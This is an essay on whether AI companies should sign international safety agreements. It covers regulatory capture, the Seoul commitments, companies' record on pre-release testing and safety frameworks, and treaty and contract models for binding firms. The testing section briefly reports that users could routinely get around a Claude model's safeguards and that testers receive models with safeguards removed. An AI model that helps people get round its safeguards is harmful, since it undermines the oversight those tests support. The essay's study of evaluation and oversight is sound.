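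AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* draws attention to the timing of the testing agreements that the American AI Safety Institute announced with companies in August 2024. It presents them as a sign that government had accepted regulation led by industry expertise. Large parts of the technology industry were then fighting SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers, although Elon Musk, whose company xAI had signed at Seoul, supported the bill.

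The companies may have been right about the science, which complicates this argument. Many independent researchers also considered the tests immature, and a legislature that writes a bad test into law may be stuck with it for years. Yew and Judge describe what else the techniques can do, but do not claim that they fail to protect people. They also do not try to establish what law governments would have passed without the techniques.

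*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the largest attempt so far to catalogue the industry's influence, has a similar limitation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. According to the abstract carried by the Social Science Research Council, the most common categories were influence over public discussion and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. But breaking copyright law is not regulatory capture, at least under Carpenter and Moss's definition, so the total measures the industry's conduct better than its success in changing rules. Zeerak Talat, who co-wrote the study, told Holyrood that the team could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and the disenfranchisement of citizens.

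In *The Silicon Valley Effect*, Arun (2025) extends the argument to international law. Arun contends that AI companies influence treaties as well as domestic rules, and that scholars who focus on states overlook this. No country can solve the problem by regulating alone, Arun argues, because companies can develop and test harmful products where rules are looser, and even strong states are "one election away from vulnerability". Arun therefore wants states to harmonise their laws in the public interest, which would require more international agreement and less corporate influence over it.

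Other writers cite the danger of capture to argue against new law of any kind. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that large technology companies will end up writing the rules meant to restrain them, and that courts should instead apply general law on harm, contracts and fraud. Carpenter and Moss had earlier complained that people who allege capture tend to call for abolishing a regulator rather than look for ways to protect it. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these warnings, particularly those from companies and investors who would gain from having no regulation.

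### Who wrote the Seoul terms

The terms agreed at Seoul are considerably similar to policies that AI companies had already published, which is consistent with companies having set those terms. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December.

| Subject | Company policies of 2023 | Seoul commitments of May 2024 |
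|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Anthropic defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI graded several kinds of risk from low to critical. | Each company defines its own thresholds for severe risk. |
| Halting | Anthropic would pause training if its models outran its safeguards. OpenAI would not release a model still graded high after safeguards, or develop further one still graded critical. | A company will not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. |
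| Revision | Anthropic could amend its policy with its board's approval. OpenAI called its framework a living document. | A company may change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons. |

In both the policies and the Seoul text, the company itself judges the risk that remains after safeguards and decides whether to stop. The clearest additions at Seoul are the loosely worded clauses on home governments and international agreements.

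So the central mechanism at Seoul had first existed in company policies, but it did not come from companies alone. ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tests models, had helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy and had promoted it publicly in September 2023. The following month, just before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a paper on good practice for developers that listed "responsible capability scaling" first. By the Seoul summit, British officials could have taken the mechanism from their own paper. Most of the sixteen signatories had published no policy with such thresholds, so the promise was new to them and potentially expensive.

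Comparing texts in this way can show where an idea came from and roughly when governments took it up, but not whether companies pressed for it or whether governments would otherwise have written something stricter. Officials may have borrowed the companies' approach because nobody else had worked one out in detail. They may also have kept the terms soft to attract signatories from China, South Korea and the Emirates. The best evidence that the text fell short of the public interest is the gap between it and what experts told Schuett and colleagues they wanted, but the survey does not show who caused it.

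Stronger proof would be a draft in which a government proposed outside verification, a company's objection to it, and a later draft without the clause. Britain and South Korea published the final text but not the drafts. Even a complete record might not show that a company caused a change. Yew and Judge point out that Google asked the European Union to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, and that the final Act contains such an exemption, with exceptions. But many independent programmers wanted the same exemption. An official who mentions a company's argument may also be preparing to reject it. Tran and colleagues cite research by Love on 854 American federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments were not accompanied by a change in the binding text.

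### Company access to the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI left a much better record. The Code gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, which ran from September 2024 until publication on 10 July 2025. Independent experts chaired the working groups, nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society could comment, and the public could read three drafts.

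The Commission also invited model developers, as the companies that would have to follow the Code, to dedicated workshops with the chairs during the drafting. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, objected in *Coded for Privileged Access* that developers could discuss the text with the people writing it, while most other participants could only submit written comments and attend large online meetings.

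The access is therefore on public record, and people can look for its effects in the drafts. One change in the third draft, in March 2025, worried civil society groups. It moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that developers had to assess to a list of risks they might consider. This reduced the developers' work, so they may have used their access to weaken the Code. The chairs may also have had a legal reason for the change, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know what companies told the chairs in the workshops and why the chairs made the change.

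Meta's later refusal to sign the finished Code suggests that developers did not get everything they wanted. But it does not settle the matter either, because a company can weaken a text substantially and still refuse to sign it.

### Lobbying without a signature

A supporter of company signatures can reply that companies already have all of this influence, and that excluding them as parties would not reduce their lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of those active in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. That lobbying did not depend on companies signing an international agreement. The European drafting process also gave developers special access before there was anything to sign.

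This is a good reply to the claim that exclusion would prevent capture, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the summits, because a signature can add to the influence a company already has. In seven of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, interviewees identified status as a channel of influence, and one described elected officials who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". A place beside heads of government confers this kind of status. Signing also gives a company a document to cite when a legislature asks why it should not be regulated.

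Publicity, however, works against capture. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. A company that has signed a public promise is easier to catch doing this, because journalists and legislators can compare the promise with its lobbying. They can do so only if the promise is specific and the lobbying becomes known, so the signature's value depends partly on lobbying disclosure laws. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough.

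Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious remedy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They saw that regulators and companies achieve more when they trust each other and deal with each other repeatedly, but that these conditions also make capture easier. Keeping the two apart would reduce the danger but lose the benefits of cooperation. They suggested adding a public-interest group as a third participant. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and have the same right to take the company to court.

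The open letter to Sunak asked for something like the second of these powers, a seat in the talks, but a seat is of little use to a group that cannot see the evidence. The Seoul text provides none of the three. Access to information would be the hardest to grant, since some test results describe how a model could help someone make a weapon. Governments could give security clearance to a few people from outside groups, but this would limit what those people could tell the public.

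Someone would also have to choose the groups, and a British trade union and an Indian consumer organisation may want different things from an AI agreement. Companies can capture outside groups too. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small circle of critics of corporate influence at an academic conference whether they had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share of them had. Ayres and Braithwaite expected this problem and proposed making the seat contestable, so that a rival group could take it from one that had grown too close to the industry.

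## Whether the companies did what they agreed to

Each of the three views implies something about what companies will do after they sign. The case for having companies sign depends on most of them keeping their word, since no court will make them. Supporters of agreements between states alone expect companies to keep a voluntary promise while it is easy to keep and to drop it once a competitor pulls ahead. People who worry about capture expect companies to keep the promises they had already written for themselves and neglect those that would let outsiders check on them. Companies have had three years to act on the Bletchley Park statement and two and a half to act on the Seoul commitments, which is long enough to compare these expectations with what happened.

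### Testing before release

The argument about testing began with a vague promise. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree in Downing Street in May 2023 to let British officials test their models before release. When he announced this in June as "early or priority access", his staff were still trying to establish what that meant. They did not know whether they would receive a model's weights, run the model on secure government computers, or get only a link to a model on the company's own servers, where the company could watch the tests.

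The British government asked for the weights, and the companies refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and if one government got them, others would ask. Officials then realised that they could run their tests by questioning the model through a chat window, so they dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. Under a compromise, the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would not type in anything classified. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the testers would ask it about a harmless one that required the same laboratory skills.

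This was a sensible way to test, but the government had to negotiate it after announcing the deal and had little to bargain with. TIME reports that officials thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to risk losing access by antagonising them.

Ministers sounded more certain in public. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records that, a week after the Bletchley Park summit, the government told the House of Commons it had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models". Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told a Commons committee that nine developers had agreed to such testing "for the most extreme risks". Emran Mian, a senior official, told the same committee that the government wanted to run its own tests because companies were rushing to market and "marking their own homework".

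In April 2024 Politico reported that the deal was not working. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) summarised the story a month later, saying that only Google DeepMind had let Britain's AI Safety Institute test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. According to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful model on public sale, without leaving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

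Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to the idea itself. He told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His objection has some force, because if twenty governments each wanted a few weeks with every new model, the delays would be long and each group of testers would add to the risk of a leak. Clegg's position is also closer than Sunak's was to the published Bletchley Park statement, which leaves most testing to a developer's home country.

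Some people who followed the subject disputed Politico's report. They wrote online that staff at the institute and at one of the companies had privately told them that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing unreleased models. This is anonymous hearsay, but Politico had also relied on unnamed people for its account of OpenAI and Meta. TIME's later reporting fits Politico's version fairly well. It named three models that the institute had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The last two were released after Politico's story appeared.

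They also disputed whether the companies had promised anything. One reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter suspected that the supposed agreement was only the summit statement, which contains no specific commitments. Another thought that, since none of the companies had told Politico that no agreement existed, they had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and broken its spirit. Their silence is weak evidence, because a company in talks with the British government had good reason not to contradict the prime minister in public. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was inconsistent. Its report referred to a "reported agreement", but in the accompanying announcement, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, its chair, Greg Clark, said that the summit had "resulted in an agreement that developers would submit new models".

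The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access and to give the company's reasons. The Labour government elected that summer replied that it was still working to secure agreements on testing before and after release, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. So the companies do not seem to have broken any published promise, but in the spring of 2024 several were not doing what British ministers had told Parliament they would. A short document stating which models the institute could test, and how long before release, would have settled most of the argument.

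### Agreements with individual companies

Access improved once governments dealt with companies one at a time. In August 2024 the American AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. The British and American institutes also began testing models together. Late that year they found that a version of Claude was better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. They also found that users could routinely get around its safeguards.

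This work was far from certain to survive Donald Trump's return to office, since many Republicans disliked regulation of any kind. The new administration kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the new government's priorities, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST.

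The American agreements allow more than Britain managed to negotiate in 2023. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the underlying model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, whereas the British testers had to keep classified material out of their questions. Most leading developers are based in the United States, so it is not surprising that they gave their home government better terms.

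Britain's institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, had tested 16 models by the end of its first year and more than 30 by October 2025, some before release and some after, always with the developer's consent (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). The government does not say which ones. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to its Gemini 3 model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with theirs. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

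On 8 July Narayan told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In another exchange, reported by Westminster Brief, a minister claimed that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, and mentioned Anthropic's Mythos. "Engaged" could mean much less than having access to the models before release. Narayan's list does not include Meta or xAI, both of which are named in the Bletchley Park statement.

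The three companies on the list are the same three whose heads met Sunak in Downing Street. They kept that promise, although at least two of them were late, and they remain free to stop. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

The effect of this access is less clear. The institute often does not publish its results or disclose whether a company changed anything because of them. It also cannot certify that a model is safe. Irving said that the science of evaluation is too weak to rule out every danger, and that with the access the institute had in early 2025, some experiments that would give more confidence could be done only inside the companies.

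### Who published a safety framework

Outsiders can check the promise to publish a safety framework more easily than any other, because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, and a framework is either public or not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy in March 2025, and still twelve when METR updated the review in December.

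Twenty companies had signed by then. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight. Six had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on a user's own device.

| Headquarters | Published a framework | Published something else | Published nothing |
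|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| China | None | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics | None |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | None | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None | None |
| France | None | None | Mistral AI |

Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, but only three of the nine others did. This weakens one of the better arguments for company signatures, that they can include companies from rival blocs. Chinese developers did sign, but METR found no framework from any of them, so their governments and competitors learned very little about where those companies would stop. Mistral missed a deadline set by a summit in its own country. Suleyman was running Inflection when he and Bremmer called for AI companies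 to become signatories.

Some of these companies may be able to excuse their late frameworks by arguing that they have fallen behind their competitors and their models no longer count as frontier AI. But they have never had to argue this, because nobody follows up when a framework is late.

METR counts published documents without endorsing their contents. A company would still be among the twelve if its thresholds were so vague that no model would ever reach them, or if they were precise and the company ignored them.

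### Changes to the promise to halt

The promise to halt, in paragraph IV of the Seoul text, makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. Two of the leading signatories have since made their policies depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that stopping would do little good if others carried on.

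Neither revision is clearly a breach. Each company published its change and the reasons for it, as the clause on evolving approaches requires. Even if that clause does not cover paragraph IV, a company would break its promise only if it went ahead with a model it had itself judged too dangerous, and outsiders would probably not find out.

The revisions damage the case for signing more than a clear breach by one company would. Having many developers promise to halt is meant to make each willing to stop because the others have promised to stop too. OpenAI and Anthropic each had that promise from all their main American competitors, and both planned in case it did not hold. They may well have been right to do so, but supporters of agreements between states would predict this.

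### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

The best-documented complaint about disclosure concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat competing models by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its safety tests. Days later it opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a card when it launched the model fully.

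Journalists also asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Google did not answer, although the company had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with evaluation results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

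In an open letter on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed members of Parliament asking them to sign. The list of signatories in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) has since grown to 63 and includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories based their accusation on paragraph VIII of the commitments, which deals with the part outsiders play in assessing risks. They asked Google DeepMind to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

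Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company told TIME that the outside experts included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it to the public.

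Whether this broke the Seoul commitments depends on how strictly one reads them. The parliamentarians were surely right that a model open to anyone on the internet has been deployed, whatever its maker calls it. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for a company to report on a model. Google eventually gave most of the information, some of it five months late and only when questioned. The letter's most useful request was for a timetable, which would supply the missing deadline.

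Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Other companies also fell short, and xAI did worse. By the end of August, it had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, Nolan wrote. OpenAI also decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since the company's own reasoning models did better on many tests. That reason is valid under the Seoul text's relative definition of a frontier model. The definition also allows a company to release a very capable model without a report as long as it has already released a better one.

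### Scores on the White House commitments

Individual cases tend to become public when a company has done something wrong, so they are a poor guide to how companies usually behave. The most systematic check covers the 2023 White House commitments, which the Seoul signatories later affirmed as best practice. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that had made the commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

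The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House's wording. A company scored a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about three-quarters. The whole team then discussed the rest. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments were vague.

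The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent, and Apple came last with 13. Average scores on individual commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that make neither mostly scored full marks |
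| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reported what its model can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share it with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
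| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of three indicators |

The figure for protecting model weights is low, but less certain than the others. The abstract gives it as 17 percent, and the detailed results put it higher only because they give Palantir full marks instead of zero.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues point out that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protected its weights well but kept quiet about it would therefore score zero. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft described some of their precautions. Some of the commitments also hardly applied to several signatories, which develop few models of their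 own and have few weights to protect.

In other ways the scoring was generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse there impossible to detect. Companies assessed themselves even more generously. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models for anyone to read. Salesforce took credit for a scheme that pays people to find security flaws, without saying that it covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each commitment beside what the company has done about it, although this is still the company's own account.

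An earlier, simpler check reached similar conclusions. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and on reports from outsiders.

Companies therefore did better on promises they could keep alone than on those that involved outsiders, which is roughly what people who fear capture would expect. The pattern also has an innocent explanation, since companies can share information only with a government that is ready to receive it, and the American institute did not exist when the first companies committed to sharing.

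### What signing changed

None of these checks shows how a company would have behaved if it had not signed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own scores, and recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that people can see what the companies changed. Nobody measured such changes in 2023, so researchers have to infer the effect of signing from timing and comparisons.

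The White House scores show little sign that the commitments had an effect. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent and the eight that followed averaged 45, but differences between the companies may explain the gap better than when they signed. Six of the first seven were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the later group's average. The high scorers are large or well-funded developers of leading models, with staff to do safety work and write it up. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The only kind of report that every company published was on what its model can do, and such reports help to sell the model.

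Signing seems to have mattered more for safety frameworks. It can't explain the first policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which predate the Seoul summit by months. But most signatories had no such policy in May 2024, and ten of the original sixteen had one by the end of 2025. METR's total did not rise between March and December 2025, after the deadline. The deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish frameworks they would otherwise have delayed or never written. All twelve companies that METR counted had signed the commitments, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that already intended to publish a framework had every reason to sign.

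Agreements with individual companies probably did more for testing than the summit texts did. They came later, each named one company and one agency, and by then the British and American governments had hired people who could use the access. Companies also gain from them, because government testers know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company's own staff are not allowed to know. The Bletchley Park statement achieved little by itself in Meta's case. It names Meta, but Meta was not among the five developers whose agreements CAISI described in May 2026, nor among the three that Narayan listed in July.

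A signature also gives critics a commitment to cite, as the parliamentarians did in their letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google gave the British institute its next major model, Gemini 3, before release, and the letter may have influenced that decision. But Google had done the same with Gemini Ultra before any company signed the Seoul commitments.

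## How an international arrangement can bind a company in law

A company cannot be a party to a treaty, but it can accept duties that a court or arbitrator will enforce. States have signed binding contracts with foreign companies for well over a century, and some international organisations also sign them. The promises AI companies made at Bletchley Park and Seoul were voluntary because governments and companies preferred it that way, not because international law required it.

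### A contract with a company is not a treaty

The leading case arose from an oil concession that Iran signed in 1933 with the British company that later became BP, after the League of Nations had mediated a dispute. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain took the matter to the International Court of Justice. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about fairly recent treaties, so Britain needed the concession to count as a treaty. It argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and an agreement between the two governments.

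The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952). It held that because Britain had not signed the concession, the contract did not create a link between the two governments or regulate relations between them. The court declared by nine votes to five that it lacked jurisdiction. In his dissenting opinion, Judge Levi Carneiro said the contract had "international significance" even though it was between a government and a company.

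The judgment leaves open whether Iran had broken its contract, but it rules out one government treating another's contract with a company as a promise made to itself. If Britain signed a testing contract with an American AI developer, Britain could enforce it against the developer. But the United States would have promised Britain nothing, and could later forbid the developer to hand over its models.

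Some arbitrators have since given companies more standing in international law. In 1977 René-Jean Dupuy, arbitrating between Libya and two American oil companies, decided that a contract with a state could give a company limited legal capacity under international law, enough to enforce that contract. Lawyers still argue about this reasoning, but an AI agreement would not need it, because the two sides can choose a national law to govern their contract and send disputes to arbitration. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitral awards under the New York Convention of 1958.

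### INTELSAT's two agreements

INTELSAT, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, admitted private companies through two linked agreements. States made a treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, which the United Nations Treaty Series published in 1981. The bodies that would pay for the satellites and use them signed a separate operating agreement. The treaty defined a "Party" as a state and a "Signatory" as either a state or the telecommunications body it designated. Many governments designated their own telephone administration, but the United States designated Comsat, a private corporation with shareholders.

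It worked as follows:

1. A state joined the treaty and undertook either to sign the operating agreement itself or to designate a body to sign it. The preamble to INTELSAT's operating agreement recites this undertaking.
2. The designated body signed, and then owed a share of the capital in proportion to its use of the system. In return it received a share of the organisation and a say in running it.
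3. The treaty came into force in February 1973, once enough states had joined and they or their designated bodies had signed the operating agreement. Neither text could operate without the other.
4. Domestic law governed relations between the designated body and its own state, according to the INTELSAT treaty. Washington therefore had to control Comsat through American law.

The signatories enforced the operating agreement themselves. A signatory that was three months late in paying its share of the capital automatically lost its rights until it paid. For other breaches, the board of governors could suspend a signatory after a warning, and the signatories could then expel it. Arbitrators dealt with legal disputes.

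This arrangement lasted for almost three decades. In 2001 the member states turned the business into a private company, Intelsat, and kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO, to make sure the company continued to provide a public service. ITSO has had trouble doing this. When Intelsat was about to merge with its competitor SES, Warren Communications News (2025) reported ITSO's complaint that Intelsat had not given it enough money in recent years. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) records that the member states have lost several of the orbital positions they had inherited in common. They lost one because a national administration asked to cancel it four days before a treaty amendment protecting such positions took effect.

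INTELSAT could discipline its signatories because they depended on satellites they owned jointly. Frontier AI companies own their models and data centres separately, so they are more like today's private Intelsat. An AI treaty could easily copy INTELSAT's two texts, but threatening to suspend OpenAI from an organisation would have little effect unless the organisation controlled something OpenAI needed.

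### Seabed mining contracts and sponsoring states

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, nobody may mine the seabed beyond national waters except under the Convention's rules. A company must find a member state to sponsor it and then sign a contract with the International Seabed Authority, in Jamaica. The contract gives the company exclusive rights to explore an area, and in return the company takes on duties such as paying fees, reporting its work and protecting the marine environment.

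Under Annex III of the Convention, the Authority can fine a contractor in proportion to the seriousness of a violation. It can suspend or end the contract only if the contractor ignores a binding judgment or keeps committing serious and wilful violations after warnings. Except in an emergency, the contractor has the right to challenge any penalty before it takes effect, in a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that can hear a company directly. Member states must enforce the chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest court.

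The sponsoring state has its own duty to make sure, through its laws, that the company keeps to the contract. If the company causes damage, the state is not liable as long as it had adopted reasonably appropriate laws and taken steps to enforce them. The chamber explained this in a 2011 advisory opinion, and added that rich and poor sponsors owe the same standard of care. It warned that companies would otherwise set themselves up in the countries with the weakest rules.

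Of the four models, this one comes closest to what many people want for AI, which is a company with enforceable duties and a government that has to supervise it. But its record is short. By 2025 the Authority had signed about thirty exploration contracts, but its members had still not agreed on rules for commercial mining. In April of that year The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, used an American subsidiary to ask the United States, which has never joined the Convention, for permission to mine. The Authority's council responded by requesting an inquiry into whether the Authority's contractors were complying with their obligations.

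AI companies could avoid being bound in the same way, and more easily. A mining company that leaves the system has to find a government willing to defy most of the world. Many frontier AI companies already have their headquarters in the United States, so they would not have to move if the country stayed out of an AI agreement.

### Vaccine contracts for an influenza pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) binds companies by contract, without a treaty. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, arguing that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After four years of negotiation, the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The framework contains standard contracts that bind whoever signs them, although it does not itself bind states as a treaty does.

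A vaccine maker that wants virus samples from the WHO's network of laboratories signs one of these contracts with the WHO and chooses at least two of six commitments. It can, for instance, donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as the doses are produced, reserve at least 10 percent for the WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. If negotiation fails to settle a dispute, the contract provides for binding arbitration on terms both sides accept.

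More than a dozen manufacturers have signed these contracts, and the WHO has estimated that it could receive over 400 million doses in a pandemic. The promises are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The contracts did not apply to Covid-19 because a different virus caused it.

Some of the doses might not arrive, for two reasons. Manufacturers can increasingly work from a virus's published genetic sequence, and one that doesn't need a physical sample doesn't have to sign the contract. The country where the doses are made may also restrict their export, as India did with Covid-19 vaccines in 2021. That country is not a party to the manufacturer's contract, so the WHO would be in much the same position as Britain in the Anglo-Iranian case.

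Even so, this is probably the easiest model to try with AI, because it needs only a willing organisation and a willing company. The organisation must have something to trade, as the WHO does with viruses. A body that tests AI models could offer its expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, or a test result that many governments would accept.

### The Christchurch Call

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Two months later Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. Its first supporters were seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight online companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter.

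The text lists commitments for governments, for online companies, and for both together. Governments commit to enforcing their laws against terrorist content, among other things. Companies commit to trying to prevent people from uploading it, reducing the risk of livestreaming it, and reporting publicly on their progress. The commitments are voluntary, and no court can enforce them. A network of civil society groups advises the supporters and can criticise them.

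The Call did lead to some changes. Companies turned the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which they had founded in 2017, into an independent organisation, and set up procedures for alerting each other during an attack. When a gunman broadcast a mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, the streaming service Twitch stopped the broadcast within two minutes, though copies drew millions of views on other sites. The Call had two advantages that an AI agreement might lack. No large company wanted to host videos of massacres, and anyone could see when a platform had failed to remove one. A company that skips an AI safety test may gain several weeks on its competitors, and outsiders may never find out.

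### A testing contract in outline

These differences are easier to see in a specific case. Suppose that a group of states has set up an international body to test AI models, and that a frontier AI company is willing to sign a contract with it. The main clauses might run as follows:

1. **Models covered.** The contract covers every model that the company trains with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any smaller one that reaches a danger threshold in the company's own tests. Whether competitors have better models makes no difference.
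2. **Access.** The company gives the body 30 days with each model before releasing it or letting staff use it widely. Testers can question versions with and without safeguards. The weights stay on the company's computers.
3. **Findings.** The body reports within 25 days. If it finds a severe risk, the company does not release the model until it has fixed the problem and passed another test, or has persuaded a technical panel that the finding was wrong.
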